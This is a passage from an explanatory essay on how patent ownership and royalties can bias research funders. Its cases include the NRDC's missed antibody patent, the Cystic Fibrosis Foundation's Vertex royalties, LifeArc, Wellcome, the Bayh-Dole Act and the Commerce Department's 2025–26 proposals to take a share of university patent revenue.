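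The National Research Development Corporation (NRDC) owned the rights to the Medical Research Council's inventions. In Times Higher Education's *Goose that lost the golden egg*, the author, evidently Milstein, recalled sending the paper on the Cambridge technique for making monoclonal antibodies for patenting before publication and getting no result. A year later the NRDC still could not identify anything to patent. Marks's history of the episode quotes the NRDC's explanation that it saw no "immediate practical applications". Hilary Koprowski's team at the Wistar Institute in Philadelphia later built on the technique and obtained the first patents on monoclonal antibodies.

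Many people in Britain saw this as a repeat of what had happened with penicillin, though *Nature* had also missed the paper's importance and shortened it. In 1993 the NRDC's side argued that a patent in 1975 would have been premature, and that the scientists would first have had to do considerable further work in secret. If so, patenting the discovery would have delayed its use by other laboratories, which took it up quickly.

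The MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *History of technology transfer* even suggests that the lack of a patent helped. Mouse antibodies were not the "magic bullet" against cancer that people had expected, and free use of the method may have encouraged scientists to do the further genetic engineering needed to make medicines. This is plausible, given how research broadened when DuPont relaxed its terms for engineered mice. But unlike the mouse study, this account has no comparison group to show what would have happened with a patent.

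One famous mistake is weak evidence that the NRDC's distance from the laboratory impaired its judgment, because it considered thousands of inventions. WARF had an office near its inventors. When James Thomson came to discuss his work on monkey stem cells in 1994, he told a member of its staff that it would be "really big someday". She had heard this from many inventors, but WARF patented the work, and Thomson went on to isolate human embryonic stem cells. Penn (2002), in *Agency's aggressive patent management protects public, professors*, reports that WARF pursued patents in about six cases out of ten. The NRDC accepted roughly half of the inventions that public bodies submitted up to 1966, so it does not seem to have been much more selective.

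### The end of the British monopoly

In 1981 the NRDC merged with the National Enterprise Board, another public body, to form the British Technology Group (BTG). The government ended BTG's right of first refusal on public inventions in 1985, and universities could then set up their own licensing offices. BTG took on more inventions from private companies. The government privatised BTG in 1992, and it listed on the stock market in 1995.

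The MRC had gained the right to patent its own inventions by the mid-1980s. According to the Cambridge laboratory's history, the MRC licensed patents on a later type of antibody to more than 40 companies. For another type, it gave exclusive licences to Cambridge Antibody Technology, a start-up founded in 1989. In return, the MRC received research funding, an equity stake and a share of royalties. Some of the inventors also received shares or options. One of the company's antibodies became Humira, an arthritis drug whose sales had passed $10 billion by the end of 2009. The MRC's licensing arm eventually became part of the charity LifeArc.

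Ending the NRDC's monopoly let scientists deal with people who knew their work, but it also gave the MRC a financial interest in the research it funded. The MRC had much less to gain from choosing a patentable project when the NRDC owned all the patents.

### Did either body change what people studied?

The clearest evidence comes from Steenbock's own laboratory. In January 1923 he told a biscuit manufacturers' association that its own chemists should handle production problems. By September 1924 he was telling a cereal company that his laboratory was doing the experiments needed for commercial use as fast as it could. He later worked on irradiated milk and tested products from shops. In 1939 he wrote that some scientific questions deserved preference because of their "utilitarian aspect".

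Apple concludes that patenting shaped Steenbock's laboratory work, although he would have called the work humanitarian. He had tried to refuse the royalties, so personal income is unlikely to explain this influence. He had promised the public a safe product and still felt responsible for making sure it worked, even though a separate patent body negotiated the contracts for him.

WARF also paid for some research to protect its market. When dairies began to prefer a rival vitamin D concentrate called Vitex, WARF financed its own concentrate and introduced it in 1937 as "a defensive measure". The new product also had a social purpose because, unlike irradiation, it did not make milk more expensive.

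There is much less evidence about WARF's grants. Faculty committees choose the recipients, and by 2002 WARF's money made up only about 5 per cent of the university's research budget, so a large effect seems unlikely. Nobody appears to have compared the projects the committees funded with those they rejected. Legal separation has made such a study harder. Apple noted in 1989 that WARF's records were closed to the public because WARF was not part of the university.

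Carl Gulbrandsen, WARF's managing director in 2002, argued that its patents protected the research agenda. If companies owned the technology, he said, "industry is going to set the agenda", whereas academic owners could use it as they wished. This is a good reason for Wisconsin's scientists to want WARF to own stem-cell patents, but scientists elsewhere would still need WARF's permission.

The closest thing to data on the NRDC is Grossfield's count of where its revenue-earning inventions came from. Defence research supplied 52 per cent of them in 1954–59 and 22 per cent in 1960–66, while the share from universities and hospitals rose from 11 to 16 per cent. These figures do not show whether any scientist chose a topic with the NRDC in mind, because they cover only inventions that succeeded and could simply reflect changes in where the government spent its research money. Milstein, at least,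 kept working on antibodies after the NRDC had shown no interest in them.

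## Charities that fund research and collect royalties

WARF and the NRDC mostly earned royalties on inventions from research that other bodies had funded. The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation, an American charity, instead paid a drug company to look for treatments and took a share of the sales in return. In 2014 it sold most of that share for $3.3 billion, about 25 years' worth of donations.

### Paying a company to look for a drug

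Cystic fibrosis is an inherited disease that clogs the lungs and pancreas with thick mucus. It affects about 30,000 Americans, a small market for a drug company. Scientists supported by the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation found the gene responsible in 1989, but by 1998 patients had a median predicted survival of only 32 years, and no promising drug for the underlying cause was in development. According to the Foundation's *Our Venture Philanthropy Model*, Foundation president Robert Beall telephoned drug companies to look for a partner, and only two called back.

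In 2000 the Foundation committed $40 million to one of them, Aurora Biosciences, whose robots could test thousands of compounds a day on cells. Vertex Pharmaceuticals later bought Aurora, and the Foundation kept paying. Scientific American's *Cystic Fibrosis Charity Sells Drug Rights to Pharma for $3.3 Billion* puts the total at $150 million.

In venture philanthropy, as Ledford describes it in *Disease Charities Bargain for New Drug Profits*, a charity helps manage a company's project and pays only as the company reaches targets set in advance. The charity loses its money if the project fails, as it would with a grant, but receives a percentage of the company's sales of the drug if it succeeds. For the Vertex drugs, the rates ranged from single digits to the low teens or just below, depending on the drug and its sales.

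The Foundation's large financial interest in the drugs came from a contract and did not depend on owning a patent. Royalty Pharma (2020), the New York company that eventually bought the right to the royalties, describes them as perpetual and "not tied to patent expirations". The Orchard Fund's royalties, by contrast, would have stopped after ten years.

The FDA approved the first of the drugs, Kalydeco, in 2012. It was the first drug to treat the cause of cystic fibrosis rather than the symptoms, but it worked only for the roughly 4 per cent of patients with particular mutations.

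### Who paid for Kalydeco

Vertex charged about $311,000 per patient per year. Common Dreams' *As Health Nonprofit Cashes In, Cystic Fibrosis Drug Remains Unaffordable for Most* (2014) reports that some patients' treatment cost up to $373,000 and that a group of doctors had called the price unsustainable.

Few patients could have paid that themselves, but most in the United States did not have to. WHYY's *With big money comes big questions for Cystic Fibrosis Foundation* describes a 27-year-old man who paid $15 a month. His employer's insurance covered most of the cost, and Vertex covered his deductible. Vertex also gave the drug free to uninsured people with incomes below $150,000. Everyone who paid insurance premiums or taxes shared the cost, including many families who had raised money for the Foundation.

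Ezekiel Emanuel, an ethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, told WHYY that the Foundation's windfall resulted from the drug's "very high price" as well as its success. At half the price, with the same number of patients, the Foundation would have earned about half as much.

Beall replied that he was worried about the price too, but that the Foundation had no say in it. He said the proceeds would go back to patients through research and services, and that Vertex would agree the drugs would not have existed without the Foundation's early money. In his view, the only conflict of interest would have been not to make such investments.

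The claim about the early money is plausible, given how few companies had shown any interest. But it justifies the $150 million better than the royalty. The Foundation could have funded the same research without asking for anything back, and Vertex would have had at least as much reason to develop the drug. The patients Kalydeco treats would still have had it, but the Foundation would not have had $3.3 billion to spend on the other 96 per cent.

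It could also have asked for a price limit instead of a royalty, much as the Orchard Fund might require cheap coating for small growers. Aurora might not have agreed. A charity that only two companies have called back can't ask for much, and companies usually find it easier to promise a share of uncertain future sales than to give up control of their prices.

The royalty probably did little to raise the price. If pills cost almost nothing to make, a company that keeps 91 cents of every dollar will maximise its income at the same price as one that keeps the whole dollar. The greater concern is that a patients' charity might have objected more strongly to the price if it had not been earning money from each prescription. The Foundation also accredits a national network of treatment centres, so its financial interest could have affected medical care as well as research.

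### Did the sale end the conflict?

Suppose the Orchard Fund sells its ten annual payments of $1 million to an investor for $7 million. If growers later abandon the coating, the investor bears the loss. The Fund can now pay for a study of whether the coating harms bees, or go back to the pruning calendar, without losing any income. In the earlier formula, r for the coating is now zero.

Xconomy's *Rethinking Venture Philanthropy After the Kalydeco Windfall* makes a similar case for the cystic fibrosis sale, arguing that the money could increase competition among companies and so give patients more treatments at lower cost. While the Foundation held the full royalty, it stood to lose income whenever a patient switched from a Vertex drug to a rival drug that earned it nothing.

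However, the $7 million the investor pays depends on how much coating it expects the manufacturer to sell, and at what price. A fund that plans to sell its royalty therefore has a strong reason to avoid bad news until the sale is complete. If it plans to sell in year four, it may put off a bee study that it would otherwise have paid for in year three. A sale also doesn't answer Emanuel's objection, because the buyer of the cystic fibrosis royalty paid an upfront sum based on the high prices it expected Vertex to charge.

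The buyer was mostly paying for drugs that the FDA had not yet approved. About 1,100 Americans were taking Kalydeco. At the list price, their treatment cost about $340 million a year, so a 10 per cent royalty would have been $34 million a year. Even allowing for sales abroad, nobody would pay $3.3 billion for that income unless they expected much more from Vertex's later drugs.

The Foundation also kept a stake after the 2014 sale. Its agreements with Royalty Pharma still entitled it to half of the royalties on any sales above $5.8 billion in a calendar year. It would receive nothing from this in an ordinary year, but it had a large financial interest in whether sales of Vertex's drugs went well beyond that threshold.

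Vertex sold $4.0 billion worth of cystic fibrosis drugs in 2019. That year the FDA approved Trikafta, which treats far more patients than Kalydeco. Royalty Pharma's *RPRX Q3 2020 Earnings Call* (2020) reported that Vertex expected sales of $6.0 billion to $6.2 billion in 2020, just above the threshold. In November the Foundation sold its remaining share to Royalty Pharma for $575 million, plus a possible further payment of $75 million.

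The Foundation may have sold cheaply. According to Royalty Pharma (2026), sales of the drugs reached $11.7 billion in 2025, $5.9 billion over the threshold. At a royalty of about 9 per cent, the Foundation's half would have come to roughly $265 million for that year. But selling gave it money it could spend at once, and protected it from the loss if a competitor produced a better drug or governments forced down the price.

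Royalty Pharma, which bought the Foundation's royalty, also took over any disputes about it. Vertex's newest combination, Alyftrek, contains a chemically modified version of the active ingredient in Kalydeco. Royalty Pharma considers the two ingredients the same and claims a royalty of about 8 per cent on Alyftrek, while Vertex has paid about 4 per cent. Royalty Pharma (2026) reports that it has begun the formal dispute process under its agreements. If the Foundation had kept the royalty, it would be in a commercial dispute with the main supplier of its patients' medicines.

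On the other hand, it can no longer offer to waive some of the royalty if Vertex lowers the price. Such an offer was never likely to achieve much, because the royalty was only about a tenth of sales. Royalty Pharma, which has shareholders, presumably has even less reason to make one.

In a letter about the 2020 sale, Boyle, by then the Foundation's president, said the goal was "to maximize the funds available to fuel our mission". The Foundation does not seem to have sold to protect its independence. The stated reasons for the Research Corporation's split also had little to do with the choice of research.

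There is some evidence that the remaining stake did not determine what the Foundation funded. In 2019, a year before selling the stake, the Foundation announced a $500 million research programme to find a cure for every patient, including those whom Vertex's drugs do not help. A permanent cure would end the need for daily pills and the royalties on them. But sales had not yet reached $5.8 billion, and a cure was probably many years away, so the income the Foundation was risking was distant and uncertain.

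The Foundation still uses this model. It funds young companies and has worked with Longwood Fund, a venture capital firm, to set up an incubator for new ones. Selling the Vertex royalty ended its financial interest in those drugs, apart from the possible $75 million, but any new agreement that included a royalty or shares would create a new financial interest.

### LifeArc, from licensing office to funder

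LifeArc, formerly the licensing arm of the Medical Research Council (MRC), moved in the opposite direction from the Research Corporation, which gave up its patents but kept making grants. According to its own history, LifeArc began in the 1980s as the MRC's technology transfer office. It later became a charity called MRC Technology and took the name LifeArc in 2017.

LifeArc's fortune came from antibodies, a field in which the NRDC had failed to see anything to patent. A patient's immune system may attack a mouse antibody, so scientists "humanise" it by replacing most of its structure with the human equivalent. In 2007 the charity agreed to humanise the antibody that became the cancer drug Keytruda, and secured a share of future royalties. Merck, which markets the drug, sold $7.2 billion worth in 2018. LifeArc had worked on three other very successful antibodies, but BioPharma Dive reports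 that most of the charity's contract and royalty revenue came from Keytruda.

In 2016 LifeArc sold a small part of its Keytruda royalty to a private equity fund for $150 million. It used some of the proceeds to set up two funds worth £30 million, one for rare disease grants and the other for investment in new companies. The following year, BioWorld reported that LifeArc expected to invest £500 million of Keytruda royalties over five years and become a major funder of research. LifeArc says it sold another part of the royalty in 2019 to a subsidiary of the Canada Pension Plan's investment board for $1.297 billion.

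LifeArc had £1.67 billion in cash and investments at the end of 2025, according to its *Annual report and accounts 2025* (2026). It aims for investment returns 3.5 percentage points above wage inflation. If it succeeds, it can spend about £58 million a year without its reserves falling behind wages, even if none of its projects produces a drug.

LifeArc has used this freedom to concentrate on rare diseases and drug-resistant infections, which attract few companies because expected sales are low. With the Gates Foundation, it also funds projects to cut the cost of making antibodies from the current $50–100 a gram to below $10. The strongest case for letting a charity collect royalties is that income from a cancer drug that needed no further charitable help now funds work on antibiotics that might otherwise have no funder.

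But LifeArc still has financial interests in particular products. Its venture arm held shares in 20 companies at the end of 2025, both to translate science into treatments and to earn a return. LifeArc describes five financings that the venture arm joined that year, one for a company developing a drug for a rare lung disease and the others for work on autoimmune conditions, inflammatory diseases, agitation in people with Alzheimer's disease, and addiction. The venture arm thus invests well beyond the charity's research priorities, which is consistent with its aim of earning a return.

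This does not have to distort the grants. Investing only in companies working on rare diseases would put the charity's money at great risk, and LifeArc has separate committees for different kinds of investment. However, a single board of trustees sets the research strategy and approves the long-term financial plan, which relies on investment income, venture returns, and revenue such as royalties. At every meeting, the board reviews a register of trustees' interests, which can reveal that a trustee owns shares in a company but adds nothing to what the trustees already know about the charity's own shares.

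LifeArc also still takes new royalties. It sometimes agrees to receive a share of the royalties from projects on which it collaborates, according to *How we're funded*. In its 2025 accounts, the charity describes impact and financial sustainability as "compatible and critically co-dependent", rather than treating royalties as a conflict to avoid.

LifeArc's history shows a risk of setting up a patent body to separate funding from ownership. If the body can keep its earnings, one great success can make it a funder. The people who choose its grants will then work for an organisation whose staff know a lot about which inventions make money. That knowledge may help them pick useful projects, but it may also make profitable ones seem more useful than they are.

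### Wellcome's whole company

The Wellcome Trust, a British charity, began as the owner of an entire drug company, a much larger interest than a royalty. When Henry Wellcome died in 1936, he left all the company's shares to trustees, who were to spend the income on medical research. For the next 50 years, the charity's grants depended on the company's profits.

The trustees sold roughly a quarter of the shares to the public in 1986. The next year the company launched AZT, the first approved drug for HIV, at a price that provoked protests. The charity then had the same kind of problem as the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation, with a larger stake in the outcome. A second sale in 1992 cut the charity's holding to about 40 per cent, and it gave up the rest in 1995 when a rival, Glaxo, took over the company.

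The main motive appears to have been financial, as with the other charities. A charity that depends on one company may have to cut its grants when a patent expires or a drug fails. The trustees put the proceeds into a wide range of investments, which were worth £39.9 billion by September 2025. Civil Society's *Wellcome’s investments near £40bn as charitable spending rises* (2026) reports that the charity spent £1.92 billion that year.

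A portfolio of that size may well include drug companies, but the amounts at stake are comparatively small. Suppose Wellcome owned £200 million of shares in one company and a favourable trial raised their price by 10 per cent. The charity would gain £20 million, or 0.05 per cent of its investments. When it owned a whole drug company, the same result could have changed its budget for years.

Selling in stages had the drawback that the trustees always had more shares to sell between 1986 and 1995, which gave them reason to want a high share price at each sale. A single sale would have ended this sooner but might have raised less money, because offering an entire large company at once can depress the price.

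### How much of a company an American foundation may own

An American foundation in Wellcome's position would probably have had to sell much sooner. Since the Tax Reform Act of 1969, federal law has limited how much of a business a private foundation may own. A private foundation typically gets its money from one person, family or company. The limits generally don't apply to public charities such as the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation, which raises money from the general public.

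The basic limit is 20 per cent of a company's voting shares, counting those owned by the foundation's managers, main donors and their families. If the founder's children own 12 per cent, the foundation may own only 8 per cent. The combined limit rises to 35 per cent if unrelated people effectively control the company. A foundation may keep up to 2 per cent however much the family owns.

A foundation that receives too many shares as a gift or bequest normally has five years to dispose of the excess. The IRS can allow another five if the holding is unusually large or complicated. A foundation that misses the deadline owes a tax of 10 per cent of the value of the excess, and 200 per cent if it still fails to sell.

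The law exempts businesses closely related to the foundation's charitable work and investments it makes mainly for charitable purposes. It also exempts businesses that get at least 95 per cent of their income from passive sources such as dividends, interest and royalties. Since 2018, a foundation has also been able to own an entire company if it did not buy the shares, the company is run independently of the donor's family, and all the profits go to charity. Wellcome might have met these conditions before 1986, but not after it sold the first quarter of the shares.

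Congress was mainly worried about families using foundations to keep control of their companies, and about managers neglecting charity to run a business. The rules therefore limit control rather than financial interest. A foundation whose only asset was 15 per cent of a $10 billion drug company could comply with the limit, even though all of its $1.5 billion depended on that company's drugs. The same would be true of a foundation with a minority stake in an AI company. The limits would not normally force a foundation to sell even a very valuable royalty, because a royalty is a right to passive income and not a share in a business.

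### What another sale is worth to each charity

The table shows what each charity would gain from an extra $100 million in sales of a product in which it had an interest. It assumes a 9 per cent royalty on the cystic fibrosis drugs.

| Charity and period | Interest in the product | Gain from an extra $100 million in sales |
|---|---|---|
| Cystic Fibrosis Foundation, before the 2014 sale | Full royalty | About $9 million |
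| Cystic Fibrosis Foundation, 2014 to 2020 | Half the royalty on sales above $5.8 billion a year | Nothing below the threshold, about $4.5 million above it |
| Cystic Fibrosis Foundation, since the 2020 sale | A possible single payment of $75 million | Nothing, unless it triggers the payment |
| LifeArc, after the 2019 sale | The part of the Keytruda royalty it had not sold | A reduced royalty |
| Wellcome, before 1986 | All the shares | All the profit on those sales |
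| Wellcome, 1992 to 1995 | About 40 per cent of the shares | About 40 per cent of the profit |
| Wellcome, since 1995 | Any shares in its general portfolio | Little or nothing |

Royalties put less pressure on the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation than profits put on Wellcome before 1986. The foundation raised about $130 million a year from donors, so it could have continued on a smaller scale if Kalydeco had failed, while Wellcome had little other income. A charity that sells its stake and invests the proceeds in a broad portfolio can keep making grants without needing any particular drug to succeed, provided it does not then buy large stakes in the companies it funds.

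## Governments: giving up title and asking for a share

The US government funds more than half of the research at American universities, so its rules on ownership matter more than those of any charity. Since 1980 it has let universities own the patents on this research and keep the royalties, though it still owns the inventions of its own scientists. Since 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, has been trying to claim a share of what the universities earn.

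### Who owned inventions before 1980

Before 1980, some federal agencies claimed the inventions they funded, some gave the rights to their grantees, and others had no stated rule (Contreras, 2022, *Academic Technology Transfer*). From 1968 the health department, which included the NIH, signed Institutional Patent Agreements that let universities with approved patent policies keep their inventions without asking permission each time. The National Science Foundation began offering similar agreements in 1973.

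Supporters of the Bayh-Dole Act often say that the government had licensed fewer than 5 per cent of its patents. Contreras repeats this estimate and puts the total at 30,000 patents, while Kerrigan, in *Innovation economy runs on small business*, puts it at 28,000. Liotta (2026) says in *Despite Trump Cabinet member's claim, taxpayer-funded science pays dividends* that the government owned the patents on all university discoveries from federal grants, which is wrong because many universities already owned theirs under the agreements.

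The 5 per cent may be accurate as a count, but it is weak evidence about universities. The legal scholar Rebecca Eisenberg pointed out in 1996 that most of these patents came from companies doing defence research, which could usually have kept title if they had wanted it. The government therefore held mostly patents on inventions that companies had chosen not to own.

Suppose companies make 100 inventions, keep the best 60 and find a use for 30 of them. The government takes the other 40 and licenses two. The companies have found a use for 50 per cent of their inventions and the government has licensed 5 per cent of its own, but if the government had owned all 100 and licensed the same 32, its rate would have been 32 per cent. The same selection happens today. GAO's *Technology Transfer* (2026), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, found that institutions declined to own 21 per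 cent of the federally funded inventions they disclosed between 2020 and 2024. In 72 per cent of these cases, the reason was low commercial potential.

The government also offered mostly non-exclusive licences, which are of little use to a company that has to pay for expensive trials. So the Act may well have helped some inventions reach the market, but the 5 per cent figure cannot show how many.

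### From disclosure to royalties

Suppose a chemist at a state university invents the Orchard Fund's apple coating on a federal grant instead. She tells the university, which has two months to disclose the invention to the agency that made the grant. The university then has up to two years to "elect title", which means telling the agency that it wants to own the invention, but generally only one year if the chemist has already published. After electing title, it typically has another year to apply for a patent. Once it has the patent, the university must try to get the coating into use and report on its efforts.

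If the university misses a deadline or does not want the invention, the agency can take title, though Contreras notes that agencies seldom do. According to GAO, institutions elected title to 56 per cent of the inventions they disclosed between 2020 and 2024 and were still deciding on another 18 per cent. A further 5 per cent were research tools or biological materials that nobody planned to patent.

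Under the Act, the invention belongs to the chemist until the chemist assigns it. In *Stanford v. Roche* (2011), a Stanford researcher had promised to assign his future inventions to the university, but later signed a visitor's agreement at a company, Cetus, that immediately assigned his rights to the company. The Supreme Court held that federal funding did not override the second agreement, so Stanford could not stop Cetus's successor from using a test for HIV. Universities now need carefully worded employment contracts to own the inventions that the Act lets them keep.

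The government receives a permanent, royalty-free licence to use the invention for its own purposes. A federal research station could spray the coating on its own apple trees, or hire somebody to make it, without paying the university, but the station could not sell the coating to growers.

The Act requires the university to share its royalties with the inventors but does not fix their share. According to Contreras, if $1 million were left after patent costs, Stanford would give $150,000 to its licensing office and about $283,000 each to the inventors, their departments and the university. Rice University would give the inventors $375,000.

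The funding agency therefore has no royalty to gain from preferring the coating to the pruning calendar. Its r in the earlier formula is zero, so this arrangement separates funding from ownership more cleanly than the Research Corporation's split. But the Act lets the institution that does the research own the patents. The agency can choose the pruning calendar only if somebody proposes it, while the university decides whom to hire and which laboratories to build, and the chemist who writes the grant proposal can expect a share of the royalties.

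### Did universities change what they study?

University patenting grew quickly after 1980, but it had already been growing in the 1970s. Mowery, Nelson and colleagues (2001) studied Columbia, Stanford and the University of California and concluded that the Bayh-Dole Act was only one of several causes of the increase, along with the growth of biomedical research. They judged the Act's effect on the content of research to be modest.

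Thursby and Thursby (2003) described data in *Science* on about 3,400 faculty members at six major research universities. Between 1983 and 1999, the universities' licensing grew more than tenfold, but the balance between basic and applied publications hardly changed. This is reassuring, but the test is crude, because a biologist who abandons plant ecology for patentable work on engineered cells could publish in basic journals throughout. The study of 3,862 life scientists discussed earlier found signs of such a shift among those who patented.

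The Act also applied to every university at once, so there is no obvious comparison group. Researchers can show that universities did not abandon basic science, but they cannot show which unpatentable projects university scientists might have proposed without the Act.

### March-in rights

The Act also gives the funding agency "march-in rights". In certain circumstances, the agency can require the owner or an exclusive licensee to license the invention to somebody else, for example if they are not making it available or cannot reasonably meet a health or safety need. These rights give the agency control over access but no income, so it still has no financial reason to favour patentable research.

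The rights are hard to use in practice. In 2009 a virus contaminated the factory where Genzyme made Fabrazyme, the only approved enzyme treatment for Fabry disease in the United States. Production fell to about 30 per cent of what patients needed. The NIH had funded the underlying research, and three patients whose doses had been cut by 70 per cent petitioned it to let other manufacturers make the drug in return for a 5 per cent royalty. The NIH refused in December 2010. Another manufacturer would have needed years of clinical studies and regulatory approval, by which time Genzyme expected to have restored its supply.

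No agency has ever successfully exercised march-in rights, according to *Executive Branch Focus on Federally Funded Inventions* (2025), advice to clients from the law firm Crowell & Moring. In 2023 the Biden administration proposed guidance that would let agencies consider a product's price when deciding whether to march in. Warren (2024) argued in a letter to the administration that the Act already allowed this.

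Even a willing agency could rarely use march-in power to cut drug prices. Jones Day's *Unintended Consequences* (2026) cites a GAO report in which as few as 18 of the 883 drugs approved since 1985 were covered only by patents with a government interest. For most of the others, a competitor with a march-in licence could still infringe a private patent. The guidance remained a draft in March 2026.

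### When the government employs the inventor

The NIH also runs its own laboratories, where it can fill all four roles, from paying for the research to collecting the royalties. Federal law requires it to pay its inventors the first $2,000 of royalties and at least 15 per cent of the rest. No inventor may receive more than $150,000 a year without the president's approval. The agency keeps what remains, mainly for research and technology transfer.

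In 2005 the Associated Press reported that NIH scientists had tested treatments on patients without telling them that the scientists were earning royalties from those treatments. The NIH had announced a disclosure policy several years earlier but put it into practice only after the news agency's inquiries. A patient deciding whether to take part in a trial might reasonably want to know about such royalties, even though they do not make the trial dishonest.

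Open the Books, a group that monitors government spending, later sued for records of royalty payments to NIH staff. The agency released the inventors' names but initially blacked out how much each had received and which companies had paid. A reader could learn that a scientist had a financial interest, but not whether it was worth $50 or $150,000, or which company's products to check for a conflict of interest.

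The COVID-19 vaccines brought in much larger sums. NIH scientists and their university collaborators had found a way to hold a coronavirus's spike protein in the shape that best provokes an immune response. Moderna agreed in 2022 to pay $400 million for past use of this technique, plus royalties on later sales. In 2024 BioNTech, Pfizer's partner, agreed to pay $791.5 million to settle a separate dispute over royalties it owed the NIH.

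When payments are this large, the cap shifts most of the scientists' financial interest to the agency. If the agency kept all of the $400 million and ten of its employees were entitled to share 15 per cent, each would receive $6 million without a cap. With the cap, they would receive at most $1.5 million between them that year, and the agency would keep the other $58.5 million of their share.

The two payments total about $1.19 billion, some of which may belong to the universities that share the patents. The total is 2.7 per cent of the $44 billion that Jones Day says the NIH provided for research in the 2023 financial year. An occasional windfall of this size is unlikely to determine the whole agency's priorities, but it could matter more to the institute that employed the inventors, because its budget is much smaller.

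### Lutnick's half

Axios' *Lutnick says U.S. should take a chunk of universities' patent revenue* (2025) reports a September interview in which Lutnick complained that the government gives universities $50 billion and gets "zero" from their patents. He compared the government to an investor who puts up all the money for a business and said taxpayers should get "half the benefit". He planned to begin with a few universities and then make a "master deal" with the rest.

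It was not clear what Lutnick wanted half of. Axios' *Lutnick wants U.S. to profit from university patents* (2025) reported that he might also claim commercial revenue derived from the patents. For the apple coating, half of the university's royalties would be $500,000 a year. A claim on the manufacturer's $20 million in annual sales could be worth far more, but it could also discourage the manufacturer from licensing the coating at all. Chan and Tierney, in *Is The Government's Claim To University Patent Royalties A Better Deal* (2026), interpret the proposal as a claim on cash flow that would leave title with the universities.

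American universities earned about $2.7 billion from patents in 2024, according to ITIF's *Taxing University Royalties Would Deliver Few Benefits but Great Harms* (2025), so half would be $1.35 billion. Lutnick said that the money would pay for Social Security, the federal pension system, and help eliminate the deficit, but it is too little to do either. It is less than 0.1 per cent of a $2 trillion deficit, and about 2 per cent of the $64.7 billion that Chan and Tierney say the government spent on university research that year. The government would actually receive less than this, because some of the patent income comes from research without federal money.

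The case for giving taxpayers a share is stronger than Lutnick's arithmetic. Taxpayers take the risk early, when most projects fail, and may later pay a high price for a patented product they helped fund. A share of the revenue from the few great successes could fund more research. Chan and Tierney argue that universities might benefit too, because a federal interest in their patents could strengthen enforcement and make them more credible to companies.

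Opponents reply that taxpayers already receive a return through useful products and taxes. If growers save money with an unpatentable pruning calendar, they pay tax on their higher profits, so the government gains from the calendar as well as from the coating. A share of royalties would add to its gain only from the coating, which could affect the choice of research.

Many of these opponents have an interest in the outcome. The Association of American Universities (AAU), which asked Congress to reject a "50% innovation tax", represents research universities that would lose income. Liotta, who defends the current system, is a university inventor with patents on HIV drugs. The Bayh-Dole Coalition exists to promote the Act, and its *New Report Shows $3.3 Trillion in U.S. Economic Output from Bayh-Dole Innovation* (2026) credits technology transfer with "as much as" $3.3 trillion in U.S. output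 since 1996. The estimate relies on a voluntary licensing survey and measures gross output, some of which would probably have occurred under different ownership rules.

The coalition's narrower claim is more convincing. The Bayh-Dole Coalition's *A University Patent Royalty Tax Would Sabotage America's Innovation Engine* (2025) says that most university licensing offices already lose money, which agrees with the older figures from the National Research Council's committee. An office that collects $3 million and spends $2.5 million on staff, lawyers and the inventors' share has $500,000 left for research. If the government took half of the gross income, the office would have a $1 million deficit and would have to find the money elsewhere or patent fewer inventions. A charge on income above costs would avoid this but raise less.

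Some critics of the current system do not want the government to take a share. Zhang (2025), in *Commerce Moves to Take Cut of Research Patents*, quotes Heather Wilson, president of the University of Texas at El Paso, who told Congress that universities do "a lousy job" of getting inventions into companies and that the Act may limit what they can transfer. Zhang also cites a 2018 article proposing that universities make commercially useful discoveries freely available. That would eliminate the financial interest that Lutnick's plan would split between universities and the government.

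The effect on research priorities would depend on who received the government's half. If it went to the Treasury, as Lutnick implied when he talked about deficits, the agencies that award grants would gain nothing from patentable work, and universities would have half as much financial reason to prefer it. If the agencies kept the money for their own budgets, they would have a financial interest in patentable work, which the Bayh-Dole Act did not give them.

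### Returns as a reason to fund

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of Lutnick's department, has already gone further with semiconductors. NIST (2025) invited research proposals that September and warned that applicants might have to give the department shares, licences, royalties or part of their revenue. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Opens New Funding Opportunity for Semiconductor R&D* (2025) calls this a departure from earlier programmes under the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises the American chip industry.

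The revised version, NIST's *Broad Agency Announcement* (2026), keeps the condition and is open to universities as well as companies. When ranking detailed proposals, officials consider "sufficient return to the taxpayer", although they give the most weight to economic and national security. A new investment fund can also buy stakes in companies instead of paying for particular projects. Before investing, officials must consider how likely the department is to make a positive return.

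In the formula, the department has openly set θ above zero. The solicitation also invites work on technical standards, which many companies could use without paying a royalty. Such a project would have the same disadvantage as the pruning calendar and would have to win funding on its other merits. But the programme is meant to bring chip technology to market, so a project that nobody expects to make money may be less useful to it than to the NIH. The department could reduce the conflict by judging commercial prospects without taking a share.

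NIST makes these awards through individually negotiated agreements that generally fall outside the Bayh-Dole Act. The Act does cover ordinary research grants, and Crowell & Moring note that it has no provision for sharing revenue with the government. Extending Lutnick's half share to all universities would therefore probably require new legislation or the universities' consent.

### The letter to Harvard

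Lutnick had already threatened Harvard. On August 8, 2025, he wrote to its president, accusing the university of failing to disclose inventions on time, favour American industry and bring inventions into use. According to MBHB's *From Technology Transfer to Takings Clause*, the department said it was beginning the process of licensing Harvard's patents to others and would take title where the university had missed deadlines. Nation Thailand's *Trump administration moves to seize or license Harvard patents* (2025), citing Reuters, reported that Harvard had more than 5,800 patents and over 900 licences in July 2024.

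The department gave Harvard until September 5 to list every patent from its federally funded research. Quarles' *March-In Rights Revisited* points out that universities already report much of this information to the government. The administration was also fighting Harvard over admissions, antisemitism and research grants at the time, so the letter is hard to treat as a routine compliance check. If a government can use patent rules to punish a university, those rules can affect academic independence even when no agency earns a royalty.

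Higher Ed Dive's *Defense Department cuts academic ties with Harvard* reported that the two sides had not reached a settlement by February 2026, and it still listed the university's patent revenue among the administration's targets. The Commerce Department does not appear to have granted any licences under the letter, and Lutnick's half share appears to have remained a proposal. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick Denies Plan to Add Value-Based Fee on US-Issued Patents* (2026) reported that he had ruled out a separate annual charge on the value of all American patents.

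NIST's solicitation, by contrast, is in force and will accept applications until September 2029 unless the agency closes it early. In October 2026 the coalition's director still objected to the wider idea. *Abandoning Bayh-Dole Endangers U.S. Innovation* (Allen, 2026) argued against managing federal research like a government-run venture fund.

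## Funding research on condition that no one patents it

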